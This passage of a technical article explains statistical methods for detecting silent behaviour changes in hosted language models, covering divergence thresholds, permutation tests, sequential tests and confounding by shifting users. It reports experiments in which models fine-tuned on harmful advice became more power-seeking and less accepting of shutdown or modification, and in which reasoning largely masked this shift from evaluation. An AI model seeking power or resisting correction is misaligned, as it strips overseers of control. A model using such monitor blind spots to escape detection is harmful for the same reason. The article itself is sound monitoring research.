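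With 50 outputs per window, the test would detect the tripling of refusals only about 30% of the time, so the p-value of 0.23, though too high to raise an alarm, is only weak evidence that the model has not changed.

*Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) studies an easier problem, in which an observer already knows both distributions and must decide which one produced a batch of outputs. It proves that ln(1/ε)/JSD outputs, with JSD in nats, are enough to keep the error rate below ε. For an error rate of 5% in the running example, that is about 200 outputs. If the observer instead guesses separately from each output and takes a majority vote, the guarantee requires about 13,000, because the vote counts a refusal the same as a full answer. A monitor should therefore combine the evidence from all its outputs before deciding. Unlike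 this observer, a monitor in practice also has to estimate both distributions from data.

### Rare symbols and repeated users

The chi-square formula becomes unreliable when some symbols are rare. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 outputs per window and an expected count of at least five for every symbol in each window, or ten to be safer. For example, if dangerous outputs rise from one to five between two windows of 1,000 outputs, the formula gives a p-value of 0.09, but six dangerous outputs placed at random in two equal windows would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time.

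With a huge vocabulary, the threshold can instead be too high, because words that appear in neither window add nothing to the JSD but still count towards B. *Non-parametric Likelihood-free Inference with Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Corander, Remes and colleagues, 2022) explicitly excludes very large alphabets from its large-sample theory.

One alternative is to simulate the null distribution. *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* estimates symbol shares from its data, repeatedly simulates pairs of windows from those shares, and computes the JSD of each pair. This avoids the chi-square approximation but still treats every output as independent.

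Outputs are often not independent, because one user may send many similar requests. Suppose a window contains ten outputs from each of 100 users, the next window contains outputs from different users, and any two outputs from the same user have a correlation of 0.2. The correlation multiplies the variance of the shares by 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 1,000 outputs contain as much information as about 360 independent ones. With three symbols, a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate would give a rate of 34%.

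Sending the same prompts in both windows has the opposite effect and makes the chi-square threshold too high. In an extreme case, a model always refuses half of the prompts and always answers the rest. Its shares never vary, so the JSD is always zero when the model hasn't changed. The chi-square formula would still set a threshold above zero, and could miss a small change that a better test would detect.

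### The permutation test

The shuffling in the customer-service example was a simple permutation test. This kind of test gets the null distribution from the company's own data, so it needs no chi-square formula. When outputs come in groups, such as all the outputs that one user received, it works as follows:

1. Compute the JSD between the two windows.
2. Pool the groups from both windows, keeping each group's outputs together.
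3. Randomly assign the groups to two new windows, with as many groups in each as before.
4. Compute the JSD between the new windows.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 9,999.
6. Count the shuffles whose JSD is at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the p-value.

Adding 1 in the last step counts the original arrangement, which would be as likely as any other if nothing had changed. It also prevents a p-value of zero. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm if p is at most 0.05.

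The choice of groups can reverse the result. Suppose 40 of a model's 1,000 outputs are refusals in week 1 and 100 of 1,000 are refusals in week 2, but 60 of those 100 went to one user. If the monitor shuffles individual outputs, it spreads those 60 refusals over both windows, and the probability of a difference this large arising by chance seems to be below one in a million. If it shuffles whole users, the 60 refusals always land in the same window, so about half of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, and the test correctly gives no evidence that the model has changed.

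If a prompt or user appears in both windows, the test should preserve the pairing. For each prompt, the monitor can swap the week-1 and week-2 answers with probability 1/2. Ten prompts allow 1,024 arrangements, but five allow only 32. Swapping every prompt leaves the JSD unchanged, so with five prompts the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or about 0.06. A company that uses only five prompts therefore can't get a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if it sends each one thousands of times.

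The same approach works for long texts. *Exploring subdomain variation in biomedical language* compares medical fields on features with 46 to more than 20,000 possible values. It uses blocks of 200 consecutive sentences because the usual approximations break down with so many values. For each field, it repeatedly assembles million-word samples from random blocks and computes the JSD between pairs of samples. These JSDs show how large a divergence can arise within a single field.

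A permutation test still assumes that the groups in the two windows differ only by chance if the model hasn't changed. If different kinds of users arrived in week 2, the test would raise an alarm even if the model had not changed. Its false-alarm rate also applies to a single test, so repeating it every week requires a further correction.

### Noise from the provider's servers

Batching can change a model's answers even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. When a language model runs on a chip, the way its sums are divided up depends partly on how many requests are in the batch. A busy server can therefore compute slightly different probabilities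 than a quiet one, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied.

A server can give users different answers to the same prompt because it processes their requests in different batches, even though identical batches would give identical results. Thinking Machines requested 1,000 answers to one prompt at temperature zero from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different ones. When it used programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates the effect of batches from true run-to-run randomness, which it describes as uncommon in modern language-model software.

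Hardware adds more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that different generations of Nvidia chips can use different programs for the same calculation, and that their matrix units round differently in ways Nvidia doesn't document. *DiFR* (2025) notes that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the problem is worst in reasoning models, where a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

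Noise that affects both windows equally does not spoil a test, because it is part of the ordinary variation between outputs. Noise shared by many outputs in only one window can cause a false alarm. For example, if a company sends its prompts at 3 a.m. one week and at noon the next, the server's load may differ for the whole window, and a test that shuffles individual outputs could mistake this for a change in the model. Spreading the requests over many hours reduces this risk, as does shuffling all outputs from one hour as a group.

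### Calibrating on an unchanged endpoint

The most direct way to check a threshold is to run the whole monitor on an unchanged endpoint and count the false alarms. Comparing two random halves of the same hour's outputs tests the arithmetic and whether the threshold allows for sampling noise. Comparing outputs from different days also tests whether it allows for variation in load and hardware.

A company that calibrates its threshold by comparing a hosted model's outputs from different days can't be certain that the model stayed the same between those days. If the calibration period includes a silent change, the company will set the threshold too high. It can also run an open-weight model on its own server, where it knows the weights are fixed, but that server won't have the provider's traffic or mixture of chips. Using both models is sensible because frequent alarms on the fixed model must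 come from a fault in the monitor.

Calibration also needs many comparisons. If 2 of 40 produce an alarm, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%.

### Kaplan's test with known changes

Kaplan provides the most complete example of this kind of calibration, although he measures changes in percentages rather than JSD. He tested two small open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can't. Thirty questions offered the model extra resources or influence, and another 30 tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote six wordings of each question, and Kaplan reviewed them. He also added 35 plainly harmful requests from an existing benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B labelled the answers.

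The null test compared two sets of answers from the same model. Across the 40 versions and settings tested, the share of aligned answers to the resource questions typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two sets. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. These 2 were false alarms, since the model had not changed. One of the other two sets of questions produced one false alarm, and the other produced none.

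To create changes of known strength, Kaplan then fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice. He compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct advice, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model's behaviour. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers to the resource questions, in percentage points.

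| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until at least three-quarters of its training data was harmful, although the same weights had clearly changed when tested with reasoning off. Kaplan also measured the model's internal activations. At 75% harmful data, they had moved 71% of the way to those of the fully harmful version along a direction associated with seeking power.

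A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at 75%, the drop was 20.9 points without reasoning and 4.7 after 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the change, but the evidence is weaker. The model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions, since less than 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning on answers without reasoning mainly affects direct answers, or that reasoning lets the original safety training take effect again.

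No alarm threshold would help detect the 75% version while reasoning is on, because its answers to these questions barely changed. But a company that later turned reasoning off to save money would get very different behaviour, so companies should test every reasoning setting they use or might switch to.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as the change his test would detect 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the resource questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. For the harmful requests, which had no alternative wordings, it was 11 to 23 points. The test is more precise for Qwen with reasoning on because about 95% of its answers are aligned, and a share close to 0% or 100% varies less.

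He treats all six wordings of a question as one group. In some comparisons, this tripled the variance he would have got by treating every answer as independent, but the variance stayed about the same for Qwen with reasoning on at 75%, where he found no change. Both versions answered the same questions, so grouping mattered most when some questions had shifted much more than others. Many published studies would need more data under these rules. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and one well-known evaluation has only eight questions.

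Kaplan also found that the unmodified Qwen scored 2.8 points lower on one rented server than on another. Most of that difference disappeared when he excluded answers that took no clear position, so the labelling may have been partly responsible. Either way, a new server could look like a small change in the model unless the monitor accounts for such differences. His study tested deliberate changes rather than real provider updates and included no closed models, so its detection limits can't be applied directly to a hosted model. A company could use the same procedure to find its own limits.

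### Statistical significance and practical importance

With enough outputs, even a trivial change becomes statistically significant. Suppose refusals rise from 5.0% to 5.1% and full answers fall from 80.0% to 79.9%. With a million outputs per window, the JSD is only 0.0000026 nats, but the p-value is about 0.005. Few companies would want an alarm for such a small change. Potgieter and colleagues propose testing whether the change exceeds a stated tolerance.

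An alarm should therefore include the change in each symbol's share and a confidence interval. In the running example with 200 outputs per window, refusals rose by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 16. The company can compare that range with the smallest rise that would bother its customers, which is easier than judging whether a divergence of 0.0147 nats is large.

Intervals are just as useful when there is no alarm. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change. For Qwen with reasoning on, the 75% version was within 2.9 points of the version trained on correct advice, not counting differences between servers. For Llama, the version trained on correct advice could have differed from the original by as much as 8.6 points. Neither comparison found a significant change, but only the first offers some reassurance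 to a company that cares about a 5-point change.

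## Choosing windows and testing again and again

A threshold calibrated for one comparison isn't enough for a monitor that runs for months. The company also has to choose how many outputs go into each window, which windows to compare, and how many false alarms it will accept over the whole period.

### How long a window should be

A longer window can detect smaller changes but delays the alarm. Suppose an endpoint returns 200 outputs a day and 5% of them are refusals. Detecting a rise to 15% takes about 160 outputs, so one day's traffic is usually enough. Detecting a rise to 7% takes 2,700 outputs, or about two weeks of traffic.

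Long windows also dilute short faults. If a fault lasts two days, only a seventh of the outputs in a 14-day window come from the faulty period. The shift in each symbol's share is a seventh of its full size, so the JSD falls to about 1/49 of its full value. Having seven times as many outputs as a two-day window doesn't make up for that drop. A window shorter than the fault leaves out useful evidence. The best window is therefore about as long as the fault, but nobody knows that length in advance. A company can run a daily test for large, brief faults alongside a two-week test for small, lasting ones.

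*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing the smallest change that matters in practice, then calculating the window size needed to detect it. If the test had less than an 80% chance of detecting that change, the paper treats the absence of an alarm as uninformative. With 200 outputs per window, the test would detect a rise in refusals from 5% to 7% only about 11% of the time, so the absence of an alarm is little evidence against such a rise.

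The two windows don't have to be the same size. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019), which also uses JSD, suggests a reference window about five times as large as the recent one. The larger reference window reduces chance variation, so detecting the tripling of refusals takes about 100 recent outputs instead of 160. Even with an unlimited reference window, it would still take about 80, because the recent window has its own sampling noise.

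### A fixed reference or two sliding windows

A monitor can compare each new window with a fixed reference, such as the week when the company approved the model, or with the window just before it. Comparing with the previous window can miss slow drift. Suppose each week has 1,000 outputs, and refusals replace full answers at a rate that rises by one percentage point a week. The table gives the probability of an alarm at a 5% false-alarm rate.

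| Refusal rate this week | Compared with last week | Compared with the original 5% week |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 13% | 13% |
| 7% | 12% | 38% |
| 8% | 11% | 69% |
| 9% | 10% | 90% |
| 15% | 8% | over 99.9% |

Comparing adjacent windows also leaves only a short time to detect a sudden change. Once both windows come from the changed model, the divergence returns to its chance level, so a monitor that hasn't detected the change by then probably never will.

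A fixed reference has its own weaknesses. Ordinary changes in what users ask accumulate over the months, and any chance error in the reference affects every later comparison. If the approval week had unusually few refusals, every later week will seem to have too many. A large reference reduces this error. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* places its reference immediately before the recent window, while *What Changed?* (2026) keeps a fixed reference and slides only the recent window. For a hosted model, the fixed reference should be the main test, because the company wants to know whether the model still behaves as it did when approved. Comparing adjacent windows as well helps date a sudden change.

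### Finding where a change happened

Model updates rarely fall exactly between two calendar weeks. Segmentation searches for the boundary by moving a cut point along the sequence and keeping the position where the length-weighted JSD between the two sides is largest. Osán and colleagues used this method to locate a known change. *Compositional Structure of the Genome* (Bernaola-Galván, Carpena and colleagues, 2023) describes how to find several boundaries in DNA by splitting the sequence at the point of largest divergence, if that divergence is significant, and repeating the search within each part.

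Zanette (2007), in *Segmentation and Context of Literary and Musical Sequences*, applied this to *Othello*, using the speaker of each of its 1,173 speeches as the symbol. The largest divergence came at speech 367, which does not end an act or scene. Othello and Desdemona have only a sixth of their speeches in the first third of the play and dominate the rest. The next split, within the first part, fell exactly at the end of Act I, when the action moves from Venice to Cyprus.

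The largest of many divergences needs a higher threshold than a single one, because every cut point is another chance for a high value. The cut points aren't independent, since moving the cut by one position barely changes either side. Azad, Rao and colleagues, in *Simplifying the mosaic description of DNA sequences*, use an approximation that treats them as a smaller number of independent tests, N_eff. For N symbols and a divergence of x nats,

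Prob(largest JSD ≤ x) ≈ [F(2βNx)]^N_eff, with N_eff = a ln N + b

Here F is the chi-square distribution function for a single comparison, and the constants β, a and b come from simulations. If N_eff were 10, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate for one cut would have a rate of 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, when applied to the largest divergence across all cuts. Osán and colleagues test their largest divergence with the formula for a single comparison, so their test produces too many false alarms.

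Li, in *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process*, avoids simulations by using the Bayesian information criterion. A cut adds B parameters to the model, namely B − 1 new shares and the position of the cut, so the rule accepts it if

2N × JSD > B ln N

With three symbols and 2,000 outputs, the JSD must exceed 0.0057 nats, nearly four times the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't correspond to a false-alarm rate the company has chosen.

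A permutation test accounts for the search over many cut points. The monitor shuffles the whole log, finds the largest divergence over all cut points, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffled logs whose maximum is at least as large as the real log's. Zanette also shuffled the sequence, but compared the real peak with the shuffled curve's average plus one standard deviation. The highest point of almost any noisy curve would exceed that threshold, although the peaks in *Othello* were well above it.

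Shuffling has to keep related outputs together, as it does when comparing two windows. Bernaola-Galván and colleagues note that the standard procedure finds spurious segments in DNA with long-range correlations, and that such sequences need a different null model. In a company's log, a daily cycle or a few heavy users could also produce spurious segments.

Even when a detected boundary is real, its estimated position may be wrong. Ré and Azad found average errors of thousands of positions when the two sides were similar. Cheong, Stodghill and colleagues (2009) found in *The Context Sensitivity Problem in Biological Sequence Segmentation* that the result also depends on what surrounds a boundary. In the *E. coli* genome, a pair of sliding windows found 2,781 boundaries when each window held 1,000 letters and 577 when each held 5,000. The larger windows dropped some weak boundaries, but they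 also made some stronger and moved others. With the recursive method, adding one boundary could shift another by about a tenth of the genome's length.

Segmentation can also miss a fault that someone later fixes. Suppose refusals triple for 300 outputs in the middle of a log of 3,000 and then return to normal. Any single cut leaves normal outputs on both sides, and the best cut has a p-value of about 0.11 even before correcting for the search over cuts. Comparing the 300 faulty outputs with the 300 before them gives a p-value of about 0.0002. Segmentation is therefore most useful for dating a lasting change after another test has raised an alarm.

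### False alarms add up

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run once a day for a year on one unchanged endpoint, gives about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one in the first 30 days is 79%. A company that watches ten endpoints with three alphabets each would get about 550 false alarms a year, and its engineers would soon stop reading the alerts.

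Testing after every output is worse than testing daily. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a monitor for an AI judge. The monitor repeated a test at the 5% level on a rolling window whenever a new score arrived, and it raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In another experiment, 16 of its 60 apparent detections came before the change.

Repeated testing and a badly chosen cut-off can each cause false alarms, and a monitor can have both problems. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran several detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that never changed. The Population Stability Index, with a cut-off of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200. Three statistical tests set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised alarms on an average of at most 0.6 days, fewer than the 1.5 expected at that rate.

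The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the probability of any false alarm in a year below 5%, each daily test must have a false-alarm rate of 0.05/365, or 0.00014. With three symbols and 200 outputs per window, this raises the threshold from 0.0075 to 0.022 nats. The tripling of refusals produces a divergence of only 0.0147 nats, so the probability of detecting it on a given day falls from 87% to about 26%. Raising that probability to 80% would take about 420 outputs per window. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show the same counts with and without it.

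A company may prefer to accept one false alarm a year, which allows each daily test a false-alarm rate of 1/365. It can also raise an alarm only when two successive tests exceed their thresholds. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, two in a row will both exceed their thresholds by chance 0.25% of the time, or about once a year.

However, tests that share a fixed reference aren't independent. With two symbols and a reference the same size as the daily windows, the daily false-alarm rate is about 0.9%, or more than three false alarms a year. Overlapping windows make the tests even more dependent, because a seven-day window updated daily shares six days with the previous one. Persistence rules also miss any fault that ends before the second test. Chauvin and colleagues, who checked 189 endpoints hourly, instead set a threshold of at least 12 standard deviations above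 the running mean.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

Unlike separate daily tests, CUSUM (cumulative sum) carries over evidence from earlier days. The method dates to E. S. Page's work in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of language models in the same tradition, which aims to detect changes quickly while limiting false alarms.

CUSUM keeps a running score, C. If the normal share of symbol x is p_x and its expected share after a change is q_x, each output updates the score as follows:

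C_new = max(0, C_old + ln(q_x / p_x))

In the example where refusals triple, a refusal adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score, a full answer subtracts 0.13, and a hedged answer adds nothing. Before the change, the score tends to fall by 0.052 per output, but it can't go below zero. After the change, it rises by 0.071 per output on average. The values 0.052 and 0.071 are the KL divergences between the two weeks, one in each direction.

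The monitor raises an alarm when C reaches a limit h. If the outputs are independent and the normal shares are correct, the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^h outputs. At 200 outputs a day, a limit of 11.2 makes that wait at least a year. If refusals triple, C reaches this limit in about 160 outputs, which is less than a day's traffic.

This speed depends on knowing both sets of shares. If the normal refusal rate were really 9%, the score would hardly fall between alarms, and false alarms would be frequent. A change in some other symbol might not raise the score. A company that isn't looking for a particular change can instead add up each day's JSD, minus the average expected by chance and a small allowance, but it has to find the limit by simulation. It also needs a very large reference, because the error in a small one would be added to the sum every day.

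A calibrated detector can still often miss changes. Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, on a real change that made an AI judge more lenient. The detector stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the change only 8% of the time.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A betting test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even if someone checks it after every output. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each new output. The bets must be fair when nothing has changed, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% limit, the test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

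For the tripled refusals, the test could multiply its wealth by q_x/p_x after each output. A refusal triples the wealth, a full answer multiplies it by 0.875, and a hedged answer leaves it unchanged. When nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

0.05 × 3 + 0.80 × 0.875 + 0.15 × 1 = 1

If refusals have already tripled when the test starts, the wealth reaches 20 after about 42 outputs. A later change takes much longer to detect because the wealth shrinks while outputs are normal. After 1,000 normal outputs it is typically down to e^−52, and it then takes about 770 changed outputs to reach 20. CUSUM avoids this delay by never letting its score fall below zero, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. As a compromise, *What Changed?* proposes starting new bets at widely spaced times and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate among them.

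### A betting test for changes in behaviour

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied this idea to language models. Their test sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier answers how to tell the two models' scores apart. For the original model's score b and the current model's score b′, the wealth is multiplied by

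(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The tolerance is ε, and setting ε = 0 tests for any change. If φ(b) is 0.2 and φ(b′) is −0.1, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.3, or 1.24 with a tolerance of 0.05. The network trains only on earlier batches, so a bet can't depend on its own result. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and the bet is fair.

The tolerance, ε, is a limit on the "neural net distance", the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1. A change within the tolerance therefore can't produce more false alarms than the chosen limit.

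In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each model during training. They compared every version with its original 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts likely to draw toxic text. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts to detect versions further away.

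To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself 24 times, using up to 4,000 prompts. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, but 24 runs are too few to measure such a rate precisely, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence. In a similar comparison with batches of 25, they also repeated the ordinary two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every batch. It raised four false alarms in 72 runs, while the betting test raised one. Testing up to 160 times per run would normally produce a larger difference. The difference may have been small because both sets of answers came from the same prompts, which makes the ordinary test raise fewer false alarms than it is set to allow.

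The second experiment tested whether a model had changed by more than a set tolerance. Richter and colleagues trained Llama 3 on five groups of harmless tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and all five versions became more toxic. One was more toxic than a version that somebody else had trained to refuse less. The tolerances ranged from 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and itself with different sampling settings, to 0.076, the distance to the version trained to refuse less. In 24 runs of 4,000 prompts each, the test detected all five versions every time at low tolerances. It detected each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original. For one version, the test still raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances above that distance, which could be due to chance or an error in the estimate.

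In the translation experiment, the tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 8B with a plain prompt and the same model with a few examples added to the prompt. BLEU measured translation quality by comparing the wording with a reference translation. Adding the examples raised Llama's average score from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297. The test distinguished Aya from plain-prompted Llama after only 100 prompts in nearly all of 32 runs.

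With larger models, the same procedure gave a tolerance of 0.0604. In ten runs of up to 600 prompts, the test then found no significant difference between Llama 3 70B, which scored 0.079 with a plain prompt, and Aya 23 35B, which scored 0.123. A company that sets its tolerance this way could allow a very large change in quality. Choosing ε is also difficult because the estimated distance for some versions kept rising as the network received more data, up to the full set of prompts.

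The test would suit a hosted model if the company saved enough of the original model's answers to compare with new ones. It also needs a good scoring program. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors. In their experiments, the second model was already different at the first prompt, so they didn't measure how long the test takes to detect a change that follows months without one.

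### When only some requests reach the changed model

Providers often introduce an update gradually, and a fault may affect only some servers. Suppose a share s of requests reaches a changed model with symbol distribution Q, while the rest still reach the original, P. The monitor's outputs then follow the mixture

P_s = (1 − s)P + sQ = P + s(Q − P)

Every difference in share is s times its full size. For small differences, the sum-of-squares approximation to JSD then gives

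JSD(P, P_s) ≈ Σ_i s²(q_i − p_i)²/(8m_i) ≈ s² × JSD(P, Q)

The number of outputs needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the JSD. When only a share s of requests reaches the changed model, the JSD for a small shift falls by a factor of s², so detecting it takes 1/s² times as many outputs. At 16%, the peak share for Anthropic's routing error, that is about 39 times as many as after a full switch.

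The factor is lower when the changed model produces a rare symbol much more often. The next table shows this for the tripling of refusals, again with an 80% chance of detection at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Share of requests affected | Overall refusal rate | Outputs needed per window | Factor for small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15% | 160 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 520 | 4 |
| 16% | 6.6% | 4,100 | 39 |
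| 5% | 5.5% | 38,000 | 400 |
| 1% | 5.1% | 915,000 | 10,000 |

A symbol that never occurred before is much easier to detect, because its contribution to the JSD is proportional to s rather than s². If a tenth of the changed model's answers were garbled, and the alphabet had a separate symbol for garbled text, a 16% rollout would take only about 6.5 times as much data to detect as a full switch. This is a strong reason to include symbols for failures that should never happen.

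### Splitting the traffic

If a fault affects only certain identifiable groups, testing each group separately keeps unaffected traffic from diluting the change. Suppose a company's traffic comes equally from six regions, and refusals triple in one of them. A pooled test needs about 3,800 outputs per window to detect this. Six separate tests, with a Bonferroni correction, need about 250 outputs per region, or 1,500 in total. But if the change affected every region, the pooled test would need only 160, so the company should run both kinds of test.

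Li found a similar advantage in a partly simulated experiment where quality fell slightly on a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of the three sampling rates tested.

It is also useful to split the data by time of day, because some faults may appear only when servers are busy. The monitor should compare each part of the day with the same hours in the reference period, since different users may be active in the morning and at night.

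The number of test accounts matters if the provider keeps sending each account to the same servers. If 16% of accounts are on faulty servers, a company that tests from one account has an 84% chance of missing the fault, however many prompts it sends. With ten independently assigned accounts, there is an 83% chance that at least one is on a faulty server.

The company should choose its splits before looking at the results. If an engineer tries splitting by region, hour, account and prompt length until one split shows a change, they have run many tests and need a threshold for the largest result among them, as with cut points.

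## When the users change and the model does not

Comparing the same region or the same hours removes some differences between users, but people in one region can still start asking for different things. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models. It found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to over 50% late that year. Programming's share of requests was probably smaller than its share of tokens, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found a shift away from programming in the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, which contained about 825,000 exchanges. Programming's share of conversations was 52% smaller under GPT-4o than under the older GPT-3.5, and health's share was 33% larger.

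### How the prompt mix changes the outputs

Shifts like these change a monitor's symbol counts because the counts depend on both the users and the model. Let a(z) be the share of prompt z in a window. These shares make up the prompt mix. Let r(x|z) be the probability that the model's answer to prompt z gets symbol x. The overall share of symbol x is then

P(x) = Σ_z a(z) r(x|z)

Suppose a model refuses 2% of coding prompts and 20% of medical prompts. In a week when 90% of prompts are about coding and 10% are about medicine, it refuses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 3.8% of them. If the mix shifts to 60% coding and 40% medicine, it refuses 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 9.2%. Refusals have more than doubled, although the model has not changed. The JSD is 0.0062 nats, and with 1,000 outputs per window the p-value is below one in a million. Better calibration won't prevent this alarm, because the distribution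 of outputs has changed.

A change in the model could produce the same figures. If the mix stayed at 90/10 and the model began refusing 74% of medical prompts, the overall rate would also rise from 3.8% to 9.2%. The refusal counts alone can't show which of these happened.

A shift in users can also hide a change in the model. Suppose the mix moves from 60/40 to 90/10 in the same week that an update raises medical refusals from 20% to 74%. The overall refusal rate is 9.2% before and after, so the JSD is zero and collecting more data would not reveal the change. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a change in a model's error among its causes and gives each cause a plus or minus sign, because some shifts reduce the error.

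### Separating the prompts from the model

The chain rule for mutual information, which also gives the loss from merging symbols, separates the two effects. JSD is the mutual information between an output's symbol X and its window W, and the same holds if each "symbol" is a pair made up of a prompt Z and the symbol of its output. Before seeing the pair, an observer's uncertainty about the window is H(W). The prompt reduces it to H(W|Z), and the output then reduces it to H(W|Z, X). The total reduction is the sum of the two steps:

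H(W) − H(W|Z, X) = [H(W) − H(W|Z)] + [H(W|Z) − H(W|Z, X)]

or, written as mutual information,

I(Z, X; W) = I(Z; W) + I(X; W|Z)

The divergence of prompts and outputs together therefore equals the divergence of the prompts plus the divergence of the outputs given the prompts. Only the last term measures the model. It is an average over prompts:

I(X; W|Z) = Σ_z ā(z) JSD_π(z)(r_1(·|z), r_2(·|z))

Here ā(z) is the prompt's average share in the two windows, and r_1 and r_2 are the model's response probabilities in each window. The weights π(z) are proportional to the prompt's share in each window. If the model responds to every prompt as before, every JSD in the sum is zero.

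The table applies this to the three cases above, with two kinds of prompt and two symbols. All values are in nats.

| What changes | Prompts | Outputs given prompts | Prompts and outputs together | Outputs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users only | 0.0633 | 0 | 0.0633 | 0.0062 |
| Model only | 0 | 0.0155 | 0.0155 | 0.0062 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.0633 | 0.0256 | 0.0889 | 0 |

A monitor that ignores prompts computes only the last column. Subtracting the prompts' divergence from it doesn't isolate the model's effect, and in the first row the result would be negative. Charting prompts and outputs separately doesn't solve the problem either, because if both charts move in the same week, the model may or may not have changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that drift in inputs and drift in predictions both receive substantial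 attention, but only two of its sources monitored the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes.

### Why rare repeats make this difficult

Estimating the last term requires several outputs for the same prompt in both windows, and real prompts rarely repeat. *GORGO* (2026) measured how much of each request matched the opening of another user's request. The overlap was about 3% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It was about 28% in WildChat, another collection, mostly because of shared templates. Exact repeats must be even rarer, since two prompts can begin alike and then differ.

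Repetition also varies by subject. A cache can reuse an earlier answer when a new request closely resembles an old one. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) lists the rate of reuse as 55% for code generation but only 6% for medical queries, which matter most in the refusal example.

If no prompt repeats, the obvious calculation fails. Every prompt in the log then belongs to just one window, so the prompt alone identifies the window. The prompts' divergence is therefore at its maximum of 0.693 nats, and the model's term is exactly zero, however much the model has changed.

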